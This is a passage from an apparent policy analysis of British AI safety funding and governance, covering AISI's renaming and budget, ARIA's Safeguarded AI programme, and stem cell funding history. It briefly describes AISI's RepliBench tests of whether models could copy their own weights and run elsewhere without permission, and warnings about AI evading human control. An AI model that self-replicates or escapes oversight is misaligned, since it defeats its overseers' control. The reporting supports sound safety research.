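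Peter Kyle, Labour's science secretary, announced AISI's new name at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. AISI would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, according to the government press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Kyle said AISI's work "won't change", although in the same press release the government ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech.

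Kyle (2025) explained the new remit ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee. He wrote that other parts of his department would deal with bias, through a small grant competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through work on AI assurance. AISI gained a team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office. AISI would also work closely with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence, to assess scientific abilities with both civilian and military uses. Kyle told AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers publish them openly.

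In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament on the day of the letter, Kyle (2025) said that the name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". Hogarth, by then AISI's chair, agreed. They were mostly right, since the evaluations AISI published with its American counterpart in late 2024 covered biology, hacking and software development. But the 2023 list had included biased outputs, so Kyle did narrow the formal remit.

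The renaming resembles the one Howard Lutnick ordered in Washington four months later, but the two governments treated research on bias differently. Kyle said other teams would handle work on bias and did not call it illegitimate, while NSF cancelled grants for related research. A British computer scientist studying unfair hiring software lost a possible partner in AISI, but the government had not declared the subject off limits.

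Britain's government had not changed since July 2024, and the more relevant change may have been the American one. Kyle spoke less than four weeks after Trump's inauguration, and three days after Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. A British institute that needs early access to American models had an obvious reason to choose a word the new administration preferred. Kyle gave Onwurah a different reason, that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body, and both reasons could be true.

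### The criticism from AI Now

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected to the partnership with the defense laboratory (Khlaaf, 2025). Khlaaf took it as a sign that the government wanted to use advanced AI in defense and national security. These models have security flaws, and an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data from a model trained on it. Khlaaf feared that officials would give such systems superficial scrutiny "under the banner of security" and approve them too early. Khlaaf thought the evaluators needed to be insulated from partnerships with industry.

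Some evidence for that last point came from the government's own press release on the renaming, which also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services. In it, Anthropic's chief executive said the company would continue to work closely with AISI on evaluating what AI can do. Kyle's department was therefore seeking closer ties with a company whose models it also tested.

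AISI's later work addresses part of the criticism. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in advanced models before their release, so its tests are not a formality. But Khlaaf worried mainly about how the government would use AI in defense, and finding a flaw in a model doesn't give AISI the power to stop a ministry from using it.

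### A flat budget until 2030

In the June 2025 spending review, Chancellor Rachel Reeves gave AISI £240 million over four years, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported. Its original funding was £100 million. In research plans published that October, DSIT (2025) put AISI's budget at £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. The drop from £66 million to £60 million is a 9 percent cut in cash terms. Over the same period, DSIT planned to raise the budget of UKRI, the main funder of university research, by 13 percent.

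DSIT wrote that the money would "maintain current operations", which is hard to do with a fixed sum while prices rise. The table shows AISI's planned budget in millions of pounds at 2025–26 prices, assuming annual inflation of 2 percent (the Bank of England's target) or 3 percent.

| Financial year | Planned budget | Value at 2% inflation | Value at 3% inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | 66 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
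| 2026–27 | 60 | 58.8 | 58.3 |
| 2027–28 | 60 | 57.7 | 56.6 |
| 2028–29 | 60 | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| 2029–30 | 60 | 55.4 | 53.3 |

By the last year, AISI would have 16 to 19 percent less to spend than in 2025–26. Over the four years, its funding would total about £36 million to £41 million less than if it had matched the 2025–26 budget each year. The effective cut would probably be larger, because AISI mostly needs people who could work for AI companies, and their pay does not follow consumer prices. The budget also has to cover grants to outside researchers, including those from its Alignment Project.

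DSIT called these figures a guide and said it would move research money between years and programs when a project ran late or underperformed. It could therefore have given AISI more or less than £60 million in a given year without a new spending review.

### The £120 million announced in October 2026

On October 24, 2026, four days before Burnham's government presented its first Budget, Chancellor John Healey announced "an additional £120 million investment" in AISI. The money is for testing, research and developing technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The £120 million equals half of AISI's four-year settlement.

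The Treasury did not specify how many years the £120 million covers. It is probably a total and not an annual amount, because the same announcement describes another item, research on AI and jobs, as costing "£10 million per year". The effect on AISI depends heavily on the period:

- Over four years, from 2026–27 to 2029–30, it would add £30 million a year and bring AISI's budget to £90 million.
- Over the last three of those years, it would add £40 million a year, for a budget of £100 million.
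- Over two years, it would double the budget to £120 million and then let it fall back to £60 million.

Any of these would more than make up for inflation while it lasted. The two-year version would be the worst for research, since AISI could not safely promise a new scientist a job beyond the second year. A budget of £100 million a year (about $134 million) would be nearly five times what Trump requested for the American testing center in 2027.

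The Budget appears to have confirmed the money, though only as part of larger totals. On Budget day, October 28, *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reported more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms. A month later, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) put the sum at £500 million for testing advanced AI, for cyber defenses that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, and described this as additional to £200 million from the last spending review. AISI alone had received £240 million in that review, so the £200 million must exclude at least some of AISI's money. It is unclear how much of AISI's funding the £500 million includes.

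Burnham's arrival does not fully explain the increase. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the increase to security incidents in the preceding months involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. Starmer might also have raised spending after those incidents. Still, after little more than three months in office, a prime minister from the same party, with a new chancellor, changed a budget that was supposed to last until 2030. The next chancellor could cut it as quickly.

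### Research on loss of control

Researchers who worry about AI systems acting against human wishes had reason to fear the word "security", which usually means protection against human enemies. Kyle tried to reassure them by ending both his letter and his statement with a warning, credited to the *International AI Safety Report*, that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. In Parliament he added that AISI would be critical to dealing with these risks.

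AISI's published work suggests that he meant it. In April 2025, two months after the renaming, it released RepliBench, a set of tests of whether a model could copy itself to other computers and keep running there without permission. The researchers split the problem into steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, stealing a copy of the model's own files and setting up the copy elsewhere, and divided these into 20 groups of tasks. The best model then available had a success rate above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 groups when allowed ten attempts at each task. The researchers concluded that models could already do many of the parts, but that none could yet complete the whole sequence. This scenario doesn't require a criminal, so the work fits "safety" better than Kyle's list of security threats.

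Ministers continued to include risks from autonomous and highly capable systems in their descriptions of AISI's work. In October 2025, Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told the House of Lords that AISI studied "risks from autonomous systems" alongside weapons, hacking and crime. That December, Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described AISI's role as gathering evidence on the risks of systems that match or greatly exceed human abilities, and said the government had to take that possibility seriously. In March 2026, a member of Parliament asked Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, about AISI's research on models' ability to "evade human control", treating it as an established part of the institute's work.

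The clearest sign of AISI's priorities is a letter that its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent to Burnham on November 29, 2026 (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). De Zoete had earlier advised Sunak on AI. The directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that this was speeding up development. They wrote that it was highly uncertain how far the process would go, and whether AI could eventually build better AI without people, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

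Burnham read part of the directors' conclusion to a committee of MPs the next day (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

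The Budget had increased AISI's funding a month before this letter, so the directors were not writing to win that money, though heads of public bodies do have an interest in describing their subject as urgent. The letter offers judgment rather than experimental evidence, but the directors see unreleased models and expressed their doubts openly.

It is harder to tell whether loss of control takes up a larger share of AISI's work than it did in 2024, because DSIT's plans list AISI as a single line and don't break it down by subject. The research featured on AISI's home page in late 2026 included a study of hacking and another of persuasion. In the hacking study, AISI found that the best openly published models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Work on loss of control has probably grown, but work on hacking and crime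 may have grown faster.

The persuasion study shows how much research a flexible label can cover. AISI ran large experiments on how conversational AI changes people's minds and published them in *Science*. In the United States, NSF had cut off research on misinformation because of its possible effects on free speech. Kyle had also told AISI not to focus on free speech, but AISI could study persuasion as an ability of the models, without judging which opinions were true.

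### The promised law

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. That November, Kyle told a *Financial Times* conference that he would also make AISI an arm's-length body, which a minister funds but does not run. The government then backed away from legislating in stages. In March 2025, Clark still told Parliament of an "ambition to bring forward legislation" on the most powerful systems (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). Asked directly in July about statutory powers for AISI, Clark promised none and said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Lloyd repeated that position in October.

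By November 2026 there was still no law. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, called AISI's work "invaluable" but listed ten gaps in Britain's rules on AI safety. One was that AISI has no legal right to see a model, so it depends on companies' consent. It also cannot make them report an incident or act on a finding they dispute. In his statement two weeks later, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluations, but he did not give AISI these powers.

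AISI relies on AI companies' consent to test their models. That consent proved fragile in September 2026, when the White House asked the companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. This request from a foreign government interrupted AISI's testing more than either of the two changes of prime minister since 2023, and extra money from the Treasury would not have helped.

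A statute might have helped, but only to a limited extent. Parliament could make early access a condition of selling a model in Britain. If the White House then told an American company to refuse, the company would have to choose which government to obey, and might release the model later in Britain than elsewhere. The MPs acknowledge that the developers of most advanced models have their headquarters in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law. Companies may also volunteer less to an institute that can punish them.

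The debate in Britain about a statute for AISI has mostly been about power over companies. A statute could also protect AISI from ministers, for example by specifying the subjects it studies or guaranteeing its right to publish. At present a minister can rename, merge or move it. By November 2026 the Commons committee was overseeing a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, while AISI's website still listed it as part of DSIT.

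AISI's independence and its close access to prime ministers therefore rest on habit. Jade Leung, who had been both the prime ministers' adviser on AI and AISI's chief technology officer, left the two full-time roles at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became AISI's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The directors' letter became public because Burnham asked AISI to publish it. A prime minister who found such a warning inconvenient might not have asked, and no law would require AISI's directors to publish it without a request.

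Parliament has less access. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that AISI had taken almost two months to confirm a request for a meeting. The delay may have been an oversight during a change of government, but if AISI wants MPs to defend it from a future minister, it has reason to reply to them promptly.

### The Alan Turing Institute

Although the Alan Turing Institute had the formal independence that AISI lacked, this did not help it much. It was founded in 2015 as Britain's national institute for data science, with AI added later. It is a charity with its own trustees, so a minister cannot rename it or choose its projects. But the government provides most of its core funding, including a five-year grant of £100 million that began in 2024.

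In July 2025 Kyle wrote to the chair, Doug Gurr, that the institute should put defense, national security and "sovereign capabilities" at its center. He suggested that it might need new leaders and said the government could review the institute's longer-term funding the following year. The institute was already reorganizing and cutting staff, and the letter left it much less choice about the direction of that reorganization.

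In August, a group of staff complained to the Charity Commission about the institute's leadership and governance, and warned that the institute could collapse if the government withdrew its funding. The chief executive, Jean Innes, announced in September that she would step down. The institute then gave defense and national security a much larger place in its plans. By then Kyle, the minister who had demanded this change, had moved to another department.

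Kyle had some reasonable grounds for intervening at the Alan Turing Institute. Critics had said for years that it covered too many subjects and had missed the rise of large language models, and a government may ask what it gets for £100 million. But Kyle changed AISI's remit just by announcing it, and with the Turing he needed only a letter that mentioned the grant, even though the trustees were legally free to refuse. A research institute designed to outlast elections therefore needs separate legal status, which gives it the right to refuse, and money from elsewhere, so that it can afford to.

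The effects on research also differed between the two cases. AISI was already doing the work that "security" described, so its scientists could largely continue. The Turing had projects on health, cities and the environment, which had to compete for a smaller share of the institute's attention when it turned toward defense.

### What the opposition parties might do

AISI has not become associated with one party in Britain, unlike its counterpart in the United States. Sunak founded it as Conservative prime minister, and Burnham told MPs that Sunak deserved credit for creating "a global asset". Two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats sit on the 11-member committee that called for a legal right of access to models, though committee members do not speak for their parties and could hold other views in government.

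The parties themselves have been less specific. In May 2026 the Liberal Democrats' spokesperson told the Commons that the party had published a paper calling for a strategy on digital sovereignty and an "integrated approach to AI", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. That aim is compatible with expanding AISI or with moving its money to British technology firms. The Conservatives would find it awkward to abolish Sunak's institute, but they could still cut its budget. Reform UK, which led national opinion polls for much of 2025, has no seat on the committee, and its intentions for AISI are unclear.

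AISI's current funding settlement runs until the end of March 2030. The next general election must take place by August 2029, so a new government would inherit at least seven months of the settlement and could start changing it in its first week.

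## ARIA and its Safeguarded AI programme

British ministers have less control over the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) than over AISI or the Alan Turing Institute, because a 2022 law gives it unusual independence. ARIA is modelled on DARPA and funds high-risk research. One of its programmes, the £59 million Safeguarded AI, began as an attempt to prove mathematically that AI systems are safe.

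The Conservatives created ARIA, and Labour later planned to more than double its budget. In November 2025, however, ARIA's managers cancelled an £18 million Safeguarded AI award shortly before applications closed. Ministers appear to have had no part in that decision.

### The 2022 Act

The UK's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* prevents ministers from using regulations to dissolve ARIA until February 2032, ten years after the Act passed. Even then, they must consult ARIA and win a vote in both Houses. A government could close ARIA sooner by passing a new Act, since no Parliament can bind the next one, but it would have to defend the closure in public through every stage of the bill.

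Ministers also cannot choose ARIA's projects. They may give it orders only where they consider this "necessary or expedient in the interests of national security". The explanatory notes to the *Advanced Research And Invention Agency Act 2022* (2022) give the example of stopping a particular activity or partnership. This limit probably protects AI research less than ARIA's other subjects, such as mitochondria, because a minister could find a security reason to intervene in work on advanced AI much more easily.

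The Act allows ARIA to favor research that could bring large benefits but is quite likely to fail. According to the Act's explanatory notes, ARIA is expected to fully achieve only a small fraction of its most ambitious goals. A new minister therefore can't claim that ARIA broke the law by backing projects that failed, but could still cite those projects when cutting its grant.

ARIA is also exempt from public procurement rules and from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request documents from most British public bodies.

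Ministers kept control of the money and the most important appointments:

| Decision | Who makes it | Limit on ministers |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of research | ARIA | May intervene only for national security |
| Annual grant | Minister | No minimum amount, and the minister may attach conditions |
| Chair and most other outside board members | Minister | May remove them on any grounds the minister considers appropriate |
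| Chief executive and other executives | Chair | May block or remove them only for national security |
| Staff pay | ARIA or its chair | Minister must consent |
| Dissolution | Minister and both Houses | Not before February 2032 |

ARIA is least protected against cuts to its grant. A hostile government could leave it with almost nothing to spend without breaking the ban on dissolving it. A government might also be able to influence ARIA through the conditions it attaches to the grant. The explanatory notes describe these conditions as ordinary rules for managing public money, but the Act doesn't limit them to that. For example, a minister could apparently require ARIA to spend its grant only in Britain.

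Changing ARIA through appointments would take longer. A minister who wanted different research could replace the chair, and the new chair would then choose the next chief executive. A chief executive can serve two terms of up to five years each.

### Budget growth under Labour

ARIA began with £800 million for its first five years. In June 2025 Labour promised it at least £1 billion over the four years to 2030, according to Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses* (2025). The detailed plans that DSIT published that October gave it £1.22 billion. ARIA's annual budget would rise from £184 million in 2025–26 to £220 million the next year, £300 million in each of the following two years, and £400 million in 2029–30. By then the budget would have roughly doubled, even after inflation of 2 or 3 percent a year. No other body in the plans would have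 grown nearly as much by then, and AISI's budget was due to shrink.

The increase shows that an agency can gain funding under a party that did not create it, but ARIA also had an ally in Labour's science minister at the time, Patrick Vallance, who had sat on its board before taking office. Nearly half of the planned increase would come in the final year, which starts four months before the deadline for the next general election. The next government could therefore cancel much of the increase before ARIA had spent it.

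ARIA does not try to spend its whole budget, which makes it a somewhat easier target for cuts. In 2025–26 it spent £152.3 million of the £183.9 million it was allowed, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). Its managers hold money back so that they can expand projects that are going well and stop others. This is sensible for a funder of risky research, but a Treasury looking for savings might conclude that ARIA did not need the remaining £32 million.

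ARIA's contracts give it some protection against cuts. By March 2026 it had research agreements worth £514.1 million, and it had spent about £145 million on research over the previous two years. If the projects are completed, it still owes around £370 million, far more than its budget for 2026–27. A minister who cut the grant sharply would have to explain what should happen to more than 200 research teams.

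Vallance's successor, Chris McDonald, took office in 2026 and promised to build on Vallance's work, but he also put more emphasis on keeping the benefits of research in Britain (Salmon, 2026, *Chris McDonald sets out the government's innovation priorities*). ARIA awarded 14.6 percent of its research money to recipients abroad in 2025–26. In September, members of the House of Lords pressed ARIA's new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, about its American partners, according to Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026). Overseas spending is a likely cause of any conflict between ARIA and Burnham's government.

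### The original plan for Safeguarded AI

Testers usually judge an AI model by asking it many questions and counting the unsafe answers. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding plan, explains that an unsafe answer proves there is a problem, but a clean result gives little evidence of how the model would answer questions nobody asked. David Dalrymple, the first programme director, wanted guarantees that ARIA compared to those people expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation.

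To put an AI system in charge of balancing an electricity grid, for example, a team would follow four steps:

1. Engineers and AI assistants write a mathematical model of the grid, including how demand can change and what can break.
2. They write a specification, which is an exact statement of what counts as safe. In one of Dalrymple's examples, the probability that the AI harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must be below 1 in 10,000.
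3. An AI system searches for a mathematical proof that the controller meets the specification under every starting condition the model allows.
4. A small, simple program checks the proof, and the controller runs only if the proof is correct.

Dalrymple called this arrangement a gatekeeper. Its main attraction is that nobody has to trust the AI system that finds the proof. A proof can be easy to check even when it is extremely hard to find, much as multiplying the prime factors of a large number is far easier than finding them.

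The proof applies only to the model, however. If the engineers leave a way the grid can fail out of the model, a controller with a valid proof could still cause a blackout. Dalrymple wanted teams to audit the models for this reason, so the models had to be readable by people as well as machines. Writing a specification may be harder still outside engineering. A power company can define a blackout precisely, but it is much less clear how to define harm from an AI system that gives medical or political advice.

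Dalrymple also hoped that good demonstrations would persuade companies and governments to use the most powerful AI only through gatekeepers. In his simplified model of their incentives, they might agree if the approach was ready within 15 years and delivered more than 5 percent of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way.

ARIA divided the work into tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to train systems that could pass the checks, and applications. It funded 22 projects on the underlying theory alone, mostly at universities. The programme's £59 million averages about £17 million a year from mid-2024 to the end of 2027, just over a quarter of the annual funding DSIT had planned for AISI.

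### The cancelled award and the move to cybersecurity

ARIA had planned to give the machine learning work to a single nonprofit, which would receive £18 million, or 31 percent of the program's money. The agency first funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, according to an archived version of its *Safeguarded AI* page.

In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 28, 2025), Dalrymple said that close to the deadline he told two colleagues ARIA would more likely than not reject every team. He said Antony Rowstron, then the chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and that he and Ilan Gur, then the chief executive, agreed.

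Their reason was that commercial AI had improved faster than Dalrymple expected when he designed the programme. He now thought AI companies would soon develop many of the abilities ARIA had planned to fund. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools for modelling and proof, which it intends to release as open-source software.

ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems such as power grids and turned to cybersecurity. Its managers had hoped that developers might keep the most dangerous AI models closed, but had concluded that this was not happening. By May 2026 Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program from the start, had replaced Dalrymple as director, and he had become an adviser. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann also writes that an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The program would therefore concentrate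 on making society more resilient.

This means using AI to prove that important software has no flaws of particular kinds. By November 2026 ARIA was giving £22 million to eight such projects, according to its current *Safeguarded AI* page. One aim is to contain AI agents, which is close to the original purpose. Another is to protect code on millions of Android phones and other devices, which is ordinary computer security, although AI makes it more urgent. The program still funds research on preventing serious harm from AI, but less of its work now concerns how AI systems behave.

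### Protection from ministers and stability for researchers

The changes to Safeguarded AI came after Peter Kyle had replaced "safety" with "security" in AISI's name, so ARIA may have been following the government. The available account of the decision comes from ARIA itself, but it is specific and believable. It names the people who made the decision, and their prediction about commercial AI is a good reason to cancel a machine learning award under any government. ARIA also moved the money to tools before it had settled on cybersecurity, which Dalrymple still described in November as a leading hypothesis.

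Kathleen Fisher, appointed as ARIA's chief executive, is a more plausible outside influence on the programme's new approach than a minister. At DARPA, Fisher had created the HACMS program, in which software mathematically proven correct withstood sustained attacks by testers, including aboard a helicopter. ARIA had already chosen Fisher when Dalrymple gave the interview, and he cited HACMS as evidence that the new approach could work. Fisher took over in February 2026.

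The cancellation therefore shows that ARIA's managers can redirect a large share of a program without a minister's approval. No minister is known to have tried to interfere with their work, so the cancellation isn't evidence that they could resist one who did. ARIA depends on its government grant, as the Turing Institute does.

ARIA was a less stable funder than researchers might expect from its legal protection. Teams that had prepared proposals for the £18 million lost the chance to compete for it, and anyone planning to apply for the second round on physical systems could no longer do so. But ARIA treated existing contract holders much better than NSF did in 2025. The tools teams kept their contracts, funding and objectives, and the existing application projects could continue to their planned end.

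As with the British supercomputers, a signed agreement protected funding much better than an announcement did. Even a signed agreement offers limited security, because ARIA expects its program directors to stop projects that aren't working. Safeguarded AI also ends in 2027, so a doctoral student who joined one of its projects in fall 2026 would probably need other funding to finish.

This flexibility is useful in a field that changes as fast as AI. If Dalrymple was right, ARIA avoided spending £18 million on something companies were about to build anyway. A funder that had to follow its 2024 plan until 2027 would have been more predictable but might have produced less useful research. However, ARIA cannot replace a funder that supports the same researchers for a decade.

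### Freedom of information and ARIA's accountability

Critics have called ARIA unaccountable since before it opened, mainly because it is exempt from freedom of information law. According to Statewatch, the Campaign for Freedom of Information argued in 2021 that the exemption was unnecessary because the law already protects commercial secrets and research interests. The regulator that enforces the law also wanted it to cover ARIA, according to the News Media Association's *Peers Voice Accountability Concerns Over ARIA FOI Exemption*.

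In opposition, Labour objected to ARIA's exemption from the Freedom of Information Act. In December 2021 its spokesperson in the Lords, Jenny Chapman, asked of the Conservative government, "do they believe in transparency, or not?" When a Liberal Democrat peer put the same question to the Labour government in July 2025, the science minister, Patrick Vallance, said it had no plans to end the exemption (Hansard, 2025). He argued that ARIA was small and had already spent 300 hours in a few months on requests under a separate law on environmental information. He also said that other countries had failed to copy DARPA's success because they kept their agencies "on too short a leash".

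Vallance's argument about the workload is weak. Three hundred hours is about eight weeks of work for one person, and ARIA had 86 staff by March 2026. The burden will also look smaller as ARIA's budget approaches £400 million. DARPA is subject to American freedom of information law, though Vallance pointed out that it is a much larger organization.

ARIA's exemption from the Freedom of Information Act stops journalists and rejected applicants from demanding its documents, but it does little to protect the agency from ministers. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 requires ARIA to give ministers almost any information they request in connection with their oversight of it. A better argument for the exemption is that publicity about failures might make programme directors more cautious, but ARIA already publishes who receives its money and openly discusses projects that it stops.

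ARIA's experience with the environmental information law suggests that broader disclosure could clear an agency of suspicion as well as embarrass it. Prospect's *Uncovering the secrets of ARIA* (2025) criticized the agency for claiming that information about the environment fell outside that law. In a later case about ARIA's research on cooling the climate, the regulator found that the agency probably had nothing more to release (ICO, *Advanced Research & Invention Agency*, 2026).

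ARIA is more accountable for its finances and conduct. The National Audit Office checks its accounts every year, the Parliamentary Ombudsman can investigate complaints about it, and committees in both Houses question its leaders. In September 2026 this scrutiny helped bring about the resignation of its founding chair, Matt Clifford, who was about to take a job at Anthropic. According to McDonald (2026), a letter to the Commons science committee, officials learned of the job on July 31 and agreed in August that Clifford could remain as chair under restrictions. The news became public on September 2, the committee's chair wrote to the government on September 4, and Clifford decided to resign on September 6 (McDonald, 2026).

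The criticism is partly right. Parliament can examine ARIA's spending and its leaders' conduct, but the public has no right to see how ARIA made individual funding decisions. People know why ARIA cancelled the £18 million award because it chose to publish an interview about it. Ending the exemption would give the public a right to request records of such decisions without giving ministers any new power over research.

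Clifford's departure also gave ministers their best chance yet to influence ARIA. He agreed to stay until November 6 while the new business and science department began looking for a successor. Whoever the department appoints will choose ARIA's future executives, and ministers can block those choices only on national security grounds.

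## Earlier cases: stem cells, gun violence and climate research

Public funding for AI safety research is too new to show how a political reversal affects a field over a decade, but three older fields can. Human embryonic stem cell research lost much of its expected federal support in 2001 and regained it in 2009. Gun violence research went more than 20 years without dedicated federal money. Climate research fared fairly well in Trump's first term but has fared much worse in his second.

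### Bush's limits on stem cell research

In 1998, James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells. These cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but obtaining them meant destroying an embryo. Since the mid-1990s, Congress has used a rider (a condition attached to a spending law) called the Dickey-Wicker Amendment to bar federal funding for research that creates or destroys embryos. Embryo research was political even before Thomson's discovery. *The Stem Cell Debates*, from The New Atlantis, describes a meeting at which government advisers, worried that a new Republican Congress would restrict embryo research, discussed how to influence public reaction.

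The Clinton administration's lawyers decided that the rider did not cover research on cells that others had extracted with private money. NIH invited proposals in 2000 but had made no grants by the time George W. Bush took office and put the proposals on hold. On August 9, 2001, Bush allowed federal funding for research on existing cell lines (populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory), but not on any created later.

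Bush's policy provided the first federal money for this research, so it was a cut only compared with what scientists had expected. But *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) explains that mouse cells had contaminated most of the approved lines, which made them poor candidates for treatments. A scientist who wanted to use newer lines needed private money and, if the laboratory also had federal grants, a physically separate workplace. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute said in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was limiting his "effort in this field" because of the burden.

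### How much research the United States lost

Furman, Murray and Stern estimated the loss by counting citations. They started with 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells that NIH had identified as important in a June 2001 report. For each year through 2007, they counted the new papers that cited them, separating those led from the United States from those led from abroad. They did the same for 51 early papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. It was also an American breakthrough of 1998, but politicians had not interfered with it. If American scientists fell behind in stem cells but not in RNA interference, the policy was a plausible cause.

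| Period | US stem cell output compared with the expected level |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–2003 | 59% lower |
| 2004–2007 | 29% lower |
| 2007 alone | No statistically detectable difference |

American scientists published only about 41 papers for every 100 that the comparison predicted in 2002 and 2003. After 2003, output from the 25 leading US research universities returned almost to the expected level, while other American institutions recovered only partly. Rich universities could raise private money. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million from donors two years later. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell below the predicted level only in 2001.

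Bush's August 2001 announcement cannot explain most of that year's drop, because a paper usually appears at least six months after the project starts. Furman and colleagues attribute the drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election, which they acknowledge may also explain some of the later decline. Their method also misses research that did not build on the 16 papers. A scientist who switched to adult stem cells would count as a loss, even if the new work was just as useful. When the researchers used other stem cell research as the comparison, the gap was clear only in 2002 and 2003, perhaps because so many scientists had switched.

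Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, reached a more positive conclusion, that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010 and found that Americans had contributed to 34 percent, the same share as in RNA interference. However, only 42 of the 1,847 papers appeared in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, so even a severe early drop would barely change the share for the whole period. Both studies therefore fit the same history, in which the United States fell behind for several years and then caught up.

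The total also obscures a loss in the work that Bush's policy targeted. American scientists fell behind in deriving new cell lines, according to research by Moon and Cho that Vakili and colleagues cite. That work accounted for less than a tenth of the papers, so its decline hardly affected the total. A count of all AI research could similarly obscure the loss of a small specialty such as interpretability.

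### California's stem cell institute

In November 2004, 59 percent of California's voters approved Proposition 71, which allowed the state to borrow $3 billion for stem cell research. The measure created the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine to award the money over about ten years, or roughly $300 million a year. By comparison, the federal government spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cell research in 2005.

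The money came too late to prevent the drop in research. Opponents sued, and the state could not sell ordinary bonds for the institute until 2007, relying on loans in the meantime. American output had begun to recover in 2004, before any state awarded research grants. State money did affect where the later work took place. Vakili and colleagues found that publications rose sharply after about 2007 in states that had funded the field early and declined in states that never funded it. California accounted for 30 percent of American publications. The early funders included states already strong in biology, so some of the difference might have appeared without state money.

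The federal limits that the institute was meant to offset ended before it had awarded most of its $3 billion. The institute broadened its work to other kinds of stem cells and to clinical trials. It outlasted the Bush and Obama administrations, but in 2019 it stopped accepting new applications because its money was running out. Its survival then depended on California voters, who approved another $5.5 billion in November 2020, this time with only 51 percent in favor.

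### Sherley v. Sebelius

Barack Obama lifted Bush's limits on March 9, 2009, and NIH approved the first new cell lines that December. Two scientists who worked with adult stem cells, James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, sued to stop the funding. They argued that the Dickey-Wicker Amendment prohibited the funding and that more applicants would reduce their chances of winning NIH grants. On August 23, 2010, federal judge Royce Lamberth decided that they would probably win and ordered NIH to stop funding the research.

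An appeals court suspended the order 17 days later and overturned it in April 2011. The court found the rider ambiguous and accepted NIH's reading, which distinguished between destroying an embryo and studying cells that came from one. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2013, almost four years after Obama's decision. The government had relied on a doctrine under which judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, so an agency could not count on the same argument today.

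No statute bars the government from funding AI safety research, which gives it a clear advantage over stem cell research. AI safety researchers can also seek private funding, as Harvard's biologists did, though private funders would probably favor well-known universities again. Stem cell scientists could use donors' money to create the cells they needed, but a university AI safety researcher with a generous donor may still need a company's permission to study its most advanced model, and the company may have an interest in the result.

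### The Dickey Amendment and gun violence research

Jay Dickey, the Arkansas Republican for whom the embryo rider is named, also wrote the rider that stopped most federal research on gun violence. In 1996, with support from the National Rifle Association, he added a condition that no injury-prevention money at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) "may be used to advocate or promote gun control." Congress also redirected $2.6 million of the agency's budget, exactly what the CDC had been spending on firearm injuries, to research on brain injuries.

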